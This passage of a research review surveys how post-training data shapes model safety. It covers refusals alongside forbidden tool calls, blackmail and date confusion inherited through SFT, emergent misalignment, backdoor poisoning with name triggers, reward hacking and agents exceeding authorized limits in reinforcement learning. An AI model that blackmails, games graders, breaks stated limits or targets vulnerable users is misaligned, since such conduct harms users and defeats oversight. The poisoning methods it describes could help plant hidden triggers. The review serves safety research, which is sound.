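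The internal cause seems partly similar to the cause of weak refusals in low-resource languages. In four of the five models, the signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

Proprietary models have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models from early 2026 and found that all of them sometimes refused a request in writing while making the forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the cases where it refused in writing, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

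With a neutral system prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, 11% to 24% were safe, depending on which of the six models was tested. The test is strict and usually counts any call to a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden, even if the model looks at the data and then refuses. Even so, most of Claude's lead came from avoiding tools, and the test can't show whether Claude would use them more carefully than the other models.

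These studies measured finished models, while Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained models to test whether safety learned in chat carries over to tool use. They fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with plain written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which included a tool call. They then gave the models new harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant web page, and counted how often the models called a tool to fetch the page.

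In three models, the share of harmful requests for which they fetched a page fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while they still fetched pages for at least 95% of harmless requests. So written refusals alone can teach some models to withhold a tool call, but after training these three still made the call for roughly 50%, 30% and 28% of harmful requests. The results come from one training run per model, and fetching a page does less harm than sending money or deleting files.

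The results for the other four models were inconclusive. One made fewer harmful calls but also fetched pages for only 81% of harmless requests. Another got stuck repeating the start of a tool call, and the last two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests.

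## Does removing examples of a behavior remove the behavior?

Removing examples of a behavior often fails to remove the behavior. Google DeepMind deleted the training prompts most closely tied to an unwanted behavior, and the behavior barely changed. It went away when the lab instead kept those prompts and replaced the responses with another model's. These results are preliminary. Why deletion fails is still unclear, but the remaining responses probably still teach the behavior, because the same model wrote both them and the deleted ones.

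### Which training stage do the traits come from?

Before filtering the data, a developer needs to know which training stage produces the behavior. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from June 2026, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this. The team ran only SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own data mix. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

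The tests covered harmful responses, over-refusal, ethical dilemmas, breaking rules to reach a goal, and cheating on a coding task. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized user prompts and had another model look for unwanted behaviors. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout, so the SFT mix is a likely source of these traits, though the team limits this claim to current Gemini models.

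A reader's comment under the post suggests instead that Google's later safety training may just be weak, which would leave the SFT scores in place. The comparison can't rule this out. It also doesn't include a pretraining-only model, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining.

Experiments on open models suggest the objection has some merit. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked the stances that models took on topics such as immigration. SFT changed these stances early and strongly, while preference training on two popular datasets barely changed them. But in those datasets, the preferred and rejected responses mostly took the same stance. The researchers then built 9,453 pairs of responses that took opposite stances. DPO on these pairs shifted a small Llama model's average probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, compared with 0.02 in a run on UltraFeedback.

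The algorithm also mattered. PPO, the reinforcement learning method common in RLHF, hardly changed the model's stances even with the new pairs, probably because it penalizes drift from the SFT model. Later training can therefore change what the model learned in SFT, given suitable data and a suitable algorithm. The Gemini result may reflect how Google trained these models more than how SFT works in general.

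### Same prompts, different responses

The team's next update, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that filtering SFT data to remove a trait that SFT produces often works surprisingly poorly. To find out why, the team studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT but Olmo 3 doesn't.

They trained copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, but with responses from different sources: Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Chinese models (Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1), and the original Olmo data, whose responses came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Because the prompts and starting model were the same, any difference between the copies should come from the responses.

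| Trait | Measure | Trained on Gemini's responses | Trained on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date confusion | How often the model doubts that it is 2026 when summarizing documents from that year | Persists | Largely disappears |
| Blackmail | How often the model blackmails someone in a fictional company | Persists | Largely disappears |
| Negative emotion | Intensity, from 0 to 10, when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong | Falls | Falls |

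The trained models showed roughly as much date confusion and blackmail as the models that wrote the responses in their training data, though they showed less date confusion and more blackmail.

The reason Olmo itself doesn't blackmail is probably that it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity. Failure to notice doesn't explain most of the drop in blackmail by Gemini. After training on the Olmo responses, Gemini noticed the opportunity only slightly less often, and when it did notice, it was the least likely of the trained models to use it.

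Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, but changing which model wrote the responses made little difference. Gemini's SFT data may include prompts that provoke frustrated responses, or it may lack examples of how to respond to repeated criticism. Pretraining seems to matter too, since Olmo showed much less negative emotion than Gemini after both were trained on Olmo data.

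### Replacing responses and deleting prompts

The team then looked for the responses that carried each trait. They used another model to flag the prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's response involved role-play (540 of the 10,000) or mentioned a date (734). For each group, they trained Gemini 3 Flash on four versions of the data. The table shows the blackmail results for the role-play prompts and the date confusion results for the date prompts.

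| Responses to flagged prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | Absent |

Replacing 5% to 7% of the responses switched the behavior on or off, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The team reports that removing displays of negative emotion from Gemini's own SFT data failed in a similar way.

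Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose every Gemini response to an ordinary prompt pushes the model toward blackmail with a small strength $b$, and every Olmo response to a role-play prompt pushes it away with strength $c$. The total push toward blackmail is then

$$\text{after deleting: } 9{,}460\,b \qquad\qquad \text{after replacing: } 9{,}460\,b - 540\,c$$

Deleting the role-play prompts leaves a positive total, however large the effect of Gemini's role-play responses was. Replacing those responses instead makes the total negative if $c$ is more than 17.5 times $b$, which is plausible if the two models differ most in role-play.

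Real behavior changes more gradually than this, rather than flipping at zero. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. Replacing 734 random responses would therefore have closed only about 7% of the gap between the two datasets, so the date prompts had an unusually large effect.

The blackmail rate was noisier and took fewer Gemini responses to change. It changed with almost every group of prompts the team tried. For example, it rose when the team used Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, and Olmo's for the rest. These prompts came from WildGuardMix, one of Olmo's safety datasets, and at least one of the two models had refused each of them. Given the noise, this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

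The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, so training on its role-play responses passes on the blackmail too. Anthropic similarly explains Claude's blackmail as the model continuing a dramatic story.

### When filtering works

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in DPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data, and DPO made the model more willing to write fan fiction with questionable content. Removing the DPO examples that matched certain text patterns didn't stop this. The SFT data contained many more such examples, so the model had probably already learned the behavior before DPO. Related DPO examples may then have strengthened it.

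Filtering worked better for formatting, such as bold text and emoji. When Bhalla and colleagues left the relevant tokens out of training, formatting returned to roughly its level before DPO. In a separate test, they planted traits in 5% of the data and then tried to filter them out. Filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words.

Some of Olmo 3's preference pairs reward fulfilling harmful requests, which may help explain why the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model became less safe during DPO. Filtering out these pairs helped less consistently than changing the reward to favor refusing harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues point out that filtering can only stop a model from learning a behavior, while a changed reward can train it toward the opposite behavior. Replacing responses has the same advantage over deleting prompts.

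### Why does the behavior survive?

The simplest explanation is that filters miss mild examples. A filter for date confusion would catch a response that states outright that the year is 2024 but might miss one that calls a recent date "hypothetical". Thousands of these mild examples could together be enough to teach the behavior. This fits both the failure of deleting examples to remove the behavior and the smooth rise in date confusion, and the Gemini experiments don't rule it out.

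Another possibility is that the model infers a whole character from the data. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them. Each example is evidence about what kind of character would respond that way. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, but not if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, in which case the code no longer suggests a malicious author.

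On this account, deleting the role-play prompts fails because the other 9,460 responses still suggest the same character. The account could also explain how 89 refusals affect blackmail, since the way someone refuses reveals a lot about them. The evidence doesn't support the simplest version, in which the model learns that it is "Gemini" and takes on all of Gemini's traits at once, because the three traits did not rise and fall together. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior their account explains.

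The team can't yet tell whether the trait persists because the model infers a character from the remaining responses or because the filter missed mild examples. The arithmetic above applies to both explanations, since in each case many responses each have a small effect in the same direction. One test would be to train on Gemini responses that show no trace of date confusion, even on close reading, and see whether the trait still appears.

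If the training prompts don't cover a situation, the model would keep its behavior from pretraining there, and deleting examples can't fill that gap. This is a weaker explanation for blackmail and date confusion, because Gemini 3 Flash behaved differently after training on the same prompts with different responses, so neither the prompts nor pretraining alone can explain these two traits. A gap in Gemini's own prompts could still explain its negative emotion.

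### Could the signal be hidden in unrelated text?

One explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a model on number sequences written by another model that preferred owls, and the trained model came to prefer owls too. If this is happening in SFT, removing every example that mentions a behavior may not be enough to remove the behavior. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that banning the tokens that carried a hidden trait often just moved the trait to other tokens.

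Cloud and colleagues saw subliminal learning only when both models shared the same base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial parameters, so the Google DeepMind team counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) weakens this argument by reporting transfer between small models with different initial parameters and even different sizes. However, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was much weaker between different models than within one model.

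The effect also may not matter in ordinary SFT. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it disappears when training updates all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA. Nature Asia notes that the original study tested only simple traits, such as favorite animals, and that the mechanism is still unclear.

The swapping experiments are better evidence against subliminal learning as the main cause. A signal hidden in unrelated text should be spread across all topics, but the date prompts affected date confusion far more than the same number of random prompts would have. Subliminal learning could still contribute to the date confusion that remains after deletion.

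If subliminal learning does contribute, checking examples one at a time would probably miss it. Liu and colleagues scored each training example by how much more likely a biased model was to write it than a neutral one was. The score correlated weakly with the example's immediate effect on the student model (0.05 to 0.27). When they grouped examples by score and trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging over groups inflates the higher correlations by removing noise, but small effects do seem to accumulate.

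Filtering could itself add a signal to the data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed 39% to 84% of the outputs from models with an unsafe trait but less than 1% of those from control models, so the pattern of surviving prompts could carry information about the trait. This can't fully explain the transfer, because the trait also transferred between larger models when the filter kept most of the data. The Gemini experiments provide no evidence of this effect either, since deleting role-play prompts from the Olmo data didn't produce blackmail.

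### Traits passed on through preference labels

Preference labels can also carry an unrelated trait, even if the model that has the trait writes none of the responses. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen2.5 7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy acted as the judge. They told the judge that it had a trait, such as loving cats, and measured how much more likely this made it to produce each sequence. They marked the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

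DPO on these pairs raised the neutral model's preference for cats by 5.5 points over a control, and its preference for lions by 9.5 points in a separate run. Reversing the labels lowered the preference for cats by 7.9 points and for lions by 3.7, which is good evidence that the labels carried the trait. The preference for pandas hardly changed in either direction. SFT on the preferred sequences changed the preferences for cats and lions by only one to two points, but it used a third as many examples.

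The judge formed each pair by choosing the best and worst of five sequences. There are 20 ways to do this, so each choice can carry up to $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information. Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit, which leaves out the judge's selection of the two sequences.

The method also relied on the judge's internal probabilities, which ordinary AI feedback doesn't use. When the researchers asked the same judge to pick the better of two sequences, the trait didn't transfer as intended. They trained one model on the judge's choices and another on the same choices with the labels reversed. The first model preferred the target animal more than the second did on only 0% to 34% of questions, depending on the animal. Using a judge fine-tuned to have the preference worked better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

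## Is harmful data harmless when it is a small minority?

Harmful data can be harmless in small amounts, but no percentage is safe in every case. In an OpenAI study, a model began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects when a quarter of its training examples contained wrong health advice. With insecure code, the same effect required three quarters. In reinforcement learning, models learned rule-breaking more slowly when only a minority of tasks rewarded it, but they eventually learned it almost as thoroughly. Adding clean data can even do harm. In several experiments, tainted examples had almost no effect by themselves but created a hidden behavior once researchers mixed in clean ones.

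### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehavior after training on a narrow bad task.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made GPT-4o misaligned, and training on correct ones didn't. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones,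 and reviewers are more likely to miss them.

Earlier safety training did not clearly protect GPT-4o. A version without it became about as misaligned as the normal version. But when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the normal one. They suspect that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses.

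To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. These results fit the persona account of Marks and colleagues, since a model that imitates a villain can predict bad advice more easily.

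### How much bad data does it take?

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in two subjects, keeping the total at 6,000.

| | Insecure code | Subtly wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share at which misalignment appeared | 75% (mild) | 25% |
| Bad examples at that share | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Share at which the toxic persona feature clearly rose | 5% | 5% |

The thresholds for the two subjects differ widely, which is a good reason not to apply either one elsewhere. The experiment also can't show whether the effect depends on the share of bad examples or their number, because every bad example replaced a good one.

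The thresholds also depend on the test. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. When the data contained only 300 bad examples, the misalignment score was still zero but the toxic persona feature rose, so the bad examples had changed the model in a way the test didn't detect.

Research on deliberate poisoning, where an attacker plants examples in the training data, doesn't give a single threshold either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several studies. In one, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In another study, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data in RLHF did not produce a backdoor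 that worked across prompts. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in training stage and in the behavior they planted, but they show that the share of poisoned data isn't always the right measure.

Good data seems to work much better after the bad data than mixed in with it. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code, then gave it 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. By contrast, including 1,500 secure examples in the original mix hadn't fully prevented misalignment. But the 44 questions can't show whether the bad behavior has disappeared or only become harder to trigger, so these results don't establish that a few corrections at the end make contamination a minor problem.

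### Benign data can hide the problem

Newer work suggests that the behavior often becomes harder to trigger. According to Clarke and colleagues, a 2026 study by Dubiński and others tested three remedies for emergent misalignment:

- mixing in benign data
- training on helpful and harmless data afterwards
- inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behavior during training so that the model doesn't learn to do it unasked

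All three suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when the test prompts contained cues from the training data. A standard safety test would have missed this because it wouldn't include those cues.

Two other experiments fit this pattern. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 examples of a harmful persona, and the persona appeared whether or not the prompt contained a trigger. When they added 3,000 benign examples, the persona appeared only with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned on every prompt. When they put a trigger in those examples and added general instruction data, the model was misaligned only on prompts with the trigger.

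Benign data sometimes removes a trait almost completely. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of subliminal learning in which a model picked up a bias by training on another model's outputs. When a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model instead, the transfer nearly disappeared.

### Clean data that strengthens tainted data

In all of these cases, the tainted data was effective by itself, and the clean data could only limit its effect. Clarke and colleagues found a stranger case, in which the tainted data has little effect until someone adds clean data. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience that claims dilution makes a remedy stronger.

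Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of the resulting lists, none of which contained words, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was Michael.

They then added up to 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With the largest addition, the student responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. It never did so for other names.

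Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 tainted lists for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture still produced no German. Training on 20 times as many tainted lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the German rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data tainted. It was zero when the data was all clean or all tainted, so testing the tainted lists alone would have made them seem harmless.

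The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which users called Michael received outdated bird names. With these examples alone, the model answered general questions like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time when the user was Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%. Both rates may be too high, because the researchers found their automated judge lenient.

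The experiment most relevant to safety used reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In the tainted examples, the assistant games the grading of a minor task after receiving an inoculation prompt, in which the assistant's only goal is to pass the grading script. In the clean examples, the untrained model answers similar tasks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". All datasets had 970 examples, and all runs had the same number of steps. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

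| Training data | Inoculation prompt | Similar prompt, not in training | Ordinary assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 5.0% | similar to the other two |
| All tainted | 6.7% | not given | similar to the untrained model |
| 20% tainted | 15.7% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 27% tainted | 15.7% | 10.7% | 3.7% |

With 20% tainted data, the model was trained on about 194 examples of reward hacking instead of 970, yet it gave more than twice as many misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt. Real users are unlikely to write that exact prompt, but a similar prompt that didn't mention reward hacking also brought out some of the misalignment. The misalignment rates are each run's highest during training, so they somewhat overstate how misaligned a finished model would be.

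### Why contrast can strengthen a trait

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the data while penalizing large coefficients. Suppose the student can associate German with two features: the task of continuing number lists, with strength $u$, and the name Michael, with strength $v$. Every tainted example contains both features, so the data fits equally well whenever $u+v=1$. A clean list has the task but no German, which pushes $u$ toward zero. One can write what training minimizes as

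$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + q\,n_c\,u^2 + a\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of tainted and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the tainted one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The last two terms are the penalty for changing the model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task affects the whole prompt while the name is only one word. Solving for $v$ gives their formula:

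$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but no number list, so only $v$ affects the answer. The next table uses their illustrative constants, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, with 5,000 tainted lists and clean lists that match perfectly ($q=1$).

| Clean lists | Strength of the task, $u$ | Strength of the name, $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
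| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean lists, the student associates German almost entirely with continuing number lists. That association has no visible effect, because a list of numbers looks the same in any language and other prompts don't involve the task. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, so the name is the only explanation left.

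The formula also explains why a model needs a minimum number of tainted lists to learn the trait. Even with unlimited clean data, $v$ can't exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which is 0.06 for 100 tainted lists and 0.25 for 500. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B started to learn the trait at about 500 tainted lists, or 0.5% of the data.

The model reproduces the general pattern but not all the details. With 30,000 lists in total, it predicts a peak near 50% tainted data, but Clarke and colleagues observed it at 30%. It predicts that tainted lists alone will never have much effect, yet a smaller language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 of them. It also leaves out the choice of optimizer, although the German effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with plain gradient descent.

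### Which clean data has this effect?

Clean data strengthens the trait most when it closely resembles the tainted data but lacks both the trigger and the trait. Clarke and colleagues tested this in the reward-hacking experiment by replacing the clean 80% of the data with other datasets.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None (all tainted) | 6.7% |
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
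| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Grade-school math | 6.0% |

The ranking makes sense because the tainted tasks were short requests for things like poems and functions, which resemble general instructions more than they resemble math problems. Differences of a point or two could be noise.

General instruction data had no such effect in the other experiments. It produced no German when it replaced all the clean number lists, and almost no 19th-century answers when it replaced the current bird names. In the bird experiment, current names for the same species provided the strongest contrast, and names of different species worked less well.

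Unrelated data also doesn't reliably cancel the effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced half of the clean number lists with general instructions, the German rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on which model had written the responses. The remaining clean lists still provided the contrast.

The trigger is just as important. Removing the names from all the prompts reduced the German rate to zero in all nine settings tested, including ones where it had been above 90%.

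An image classifier showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't specific to language models. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of other patched digits for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

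All the language experiments used small models, and nearly all used LoRA. Nobody has shown homeopathic learning in a large commercial model. But the conditions for it could arise by accident when a lab trains one general model on the outputs of several specialists. If the coding specialist has a bad trait, its outputs would be the tainted data, the other specialists' outputs the clean data, and coding the trigger. Clarke and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

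### Tasks that reward rule-breaking

In reinforcement learning, harmful data can be a task whose scoring favors bad behavior. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) uses such tasks with an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B. In the API task, the agent completes computing jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service, up to an authorized limit that the instructions state clearly. It can do the job within the limit, but exceeding it gets more work done and earns more reward than any approach that follows the rules. A second task, Allocation, has a similar conflict over resources.

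Shen mixed these conflict tasks with ordinary ones, where a higher limit allowed the same actions. The table compares two mixes after the same amount of training. "Profitable violations" are attempts that broke a rule and earned more than any permitted approach could.

| Task | Conflict tasks in training | Profitable violations | Finished within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 25% | 18.8% | 70.8% |
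| API | 100% | 81.3% | 16.7% |
| Allocation | 25% | 25.0% | 47.9% |
| Allocation | 100% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

With longer training, dilution made no visible difference on the API task, where it had looked like good protection. When Shen kept training on the 25% mix, profitable violations reached 97.9% on API and 83.3% on Allocation after 128 updates. The mixes with about 50% and 100% conflict tasks both ended at 95.8% on API. Each figure comes from 48 attempts, so the difference between 97.9% and 95.8% is a single attempt.

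The usual signs of progress wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the agent did more real work as training continued, including on tasks where it had full permission.

Models can also learn to misbehave only with certain users. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained models on simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful advice that told them what they wanted to hear. It didn't vary that share, but it cites earlier work by Williams and colleagues in which harmful behavior emerged reliably even when few users were vulnerable in this way. Those models learned to target the vulnerable users, so an average over all users would hide most of the harm.

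### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

A result from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps explain why a minority of tasks can have such a large effect. Suppose a model gives response $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and gets reward $R(y)$. Let $z(y)$ be 1 if the response breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each response's probability changes in proportion to $p(y)\,(R(y)-\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the average reward. The rate of rule-breaking then changes in proportion to

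$$\sum_y z(y)\,p(y)\,\big(R(y)-\bar R\big) = \mathrm{Cov}(z,R)$$

The covariance on the right is positive when rule-breaking responses tend to score above average, even if the reward doesn't depend on rule-breaking itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation where reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action. A trait spread if it happened to go along with that quality and declined if it went against it. A trait that no action showed couldn't spread.

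For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance is $p(1-p)\,\Delta$, where $p$ is now the trait's rate and $\Delta$ is how much more reward responses with the trait earn on average. If $\Delta$ is constant and the trait matters in only a share $w$ of the tasks, solving this gives

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + k\,w\,\Delta\,t$$

where $t$ is training time and $k$ is a constant. The share affects only the speed. With 25% conflict tasks, the violation rate follows the same path as with 100% but takes four times as long.

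Shen's API results roughly match this. In a related comparison, the untrained model committed profitable violations in 12.5% of attempts. If full exposure raises that to 81.3%, the formula predicts about 25% at a quarter of the speed, and Shen observed 18.8%. At that speed, reaching 97.9% should take nearly seven times as much training as the first comparison. This is only a rough check, because the 12.5% may come from a different set of test tasks and $\Delta$ doesn't stay constant in real training.

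The formula also shows that starting from a low rate gives little protection. At full exposure, a behavior that starts at 1% takes 4.6 units of $k\Delta t$ to reach 50%. A behavior that starts at 0.01% is 100 times rarer but takes only twice as long, 9.2 units.

A rare behavior may not become more common if the model never tries it during training. The chance that the model tries it depends on the method. A response that a model gives 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of appearing in five attempts and an 80% chance of appearing in 160. Eshuijs and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst from 160 conversations, so a rare harmful response could more easily enter their training data. Shen saw violations emerge in nine API cases where the untrained model had shown none in 36 attempts. This doesn't contradict the theory, since a model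 with a true violation rate of 2% would show none in 36 attempts about half the time.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to full-scale training. It predicts how common a behavior will become from how common it is after SFT and how much the reward favors it. A related equation predicts the gain in each part of the reward. With one constant fitted on a single run, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The report agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that behavior after SFT is informative, but it also found that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common a behavior is, so one that looks negligible after SFT can still become common if the reward favors it.

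### Varied training and reward-seeking

Diluting each flawed task among many different tasks could encourage reward-seeking, a more general problem in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly. For example, it may avoid cheating on a coding test because it expects the grader to notice. Removing every task that a model can cheat on would therefore stop reward hacking on those tasks but might not stop reward-seeking.

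Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose training time $T$ is divided equally among $m$ environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets reinforced for a time $T/m$, while reward-seeking gets reinforced throughout. If both earn the same advantage $s$, then within any one environment training multiplies the ratio of reward-seeking to the local trick by

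$$e^{\,sT(1-1/m)}$$

Suppose reward-seeking starts out 100 times rarer than the trick, and $sT=10$. With one environment, it stays 100 times rarer. With two, it ends up about 1.5 times as common as the trick, and with ten, about 81 times as common. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that reward-seeking carries over fully from one environment to the next.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

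The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning and taught them that the grader favored one thing and users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored. But vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find the effect. Neither study directly tested the prediction about variety. That would require training one copy of a model on a few environments and another copy on many, with the same total compute.

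### When dilution protects, delays or backfires

The outcome depends on what the rest of the data teaches about the bad behavior. Suppose a share $w$ of the data pushes the model toward the behavior with strength $s$, and the rest pushes against it with strength $r$. The behavior spreads if

$$w\,s > (1-w)\,r, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad w > \frac{r}{r+s}$$

If the other data has no bearing on the behavior, $r$ is zero and any share of harmful data above zero is eventually enough to produce it. Dilution then only delays the behavior, as in Shen's experiment, where the ordinary tasks never penalized going over a limit. This is consistent with the earlier point about gradient shares, that common examples don't by themselves weaken the effect of rare ones.

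Diluting harmful data can protect a model if the other data pushes against the behavior that the harmful data teaches. Correct answers to the same kinds of question probably do this, which would explain why Wang and colleagues found thresholds at all. If so, secure code opposed insecure code more effectively than good health advice opposed bad. This opposition could also explain why Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that replacing responses removed behaviors but deleting the prompts did not.

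In reinforcement learning, a developer can discourage rule-breaking through the reward. Shen subtracted one point for any task in which the agent broke a rule. In a separate API test, the rate of profitable violations was zero after this training, compared with 70.8% after training on the task reward alone, and the agent still did nearly as much work when it had full permission. Adding the penalty after the agent had learned to break the rules only partly reversed the habit. The penalty also requires a program that can detect violations, which is much easier to write for a request limit than for bad advice.

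Dilution backfires when the model can tell the bad examples from the good ones by a feature unrelated to the harm, such as a name, a system prompt or the style of one source. The calculation above doesn't cover this case because it treats the behavior as a single quantity, while the model can learn to do it only in some contexts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing templates and tags that identify the data's source, though they haven't tested this. Until someone does, a developer who mixes data from several sources should train on the full mix and then test the model with prompts that imitate each source.

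## Can the best shares be calculated?

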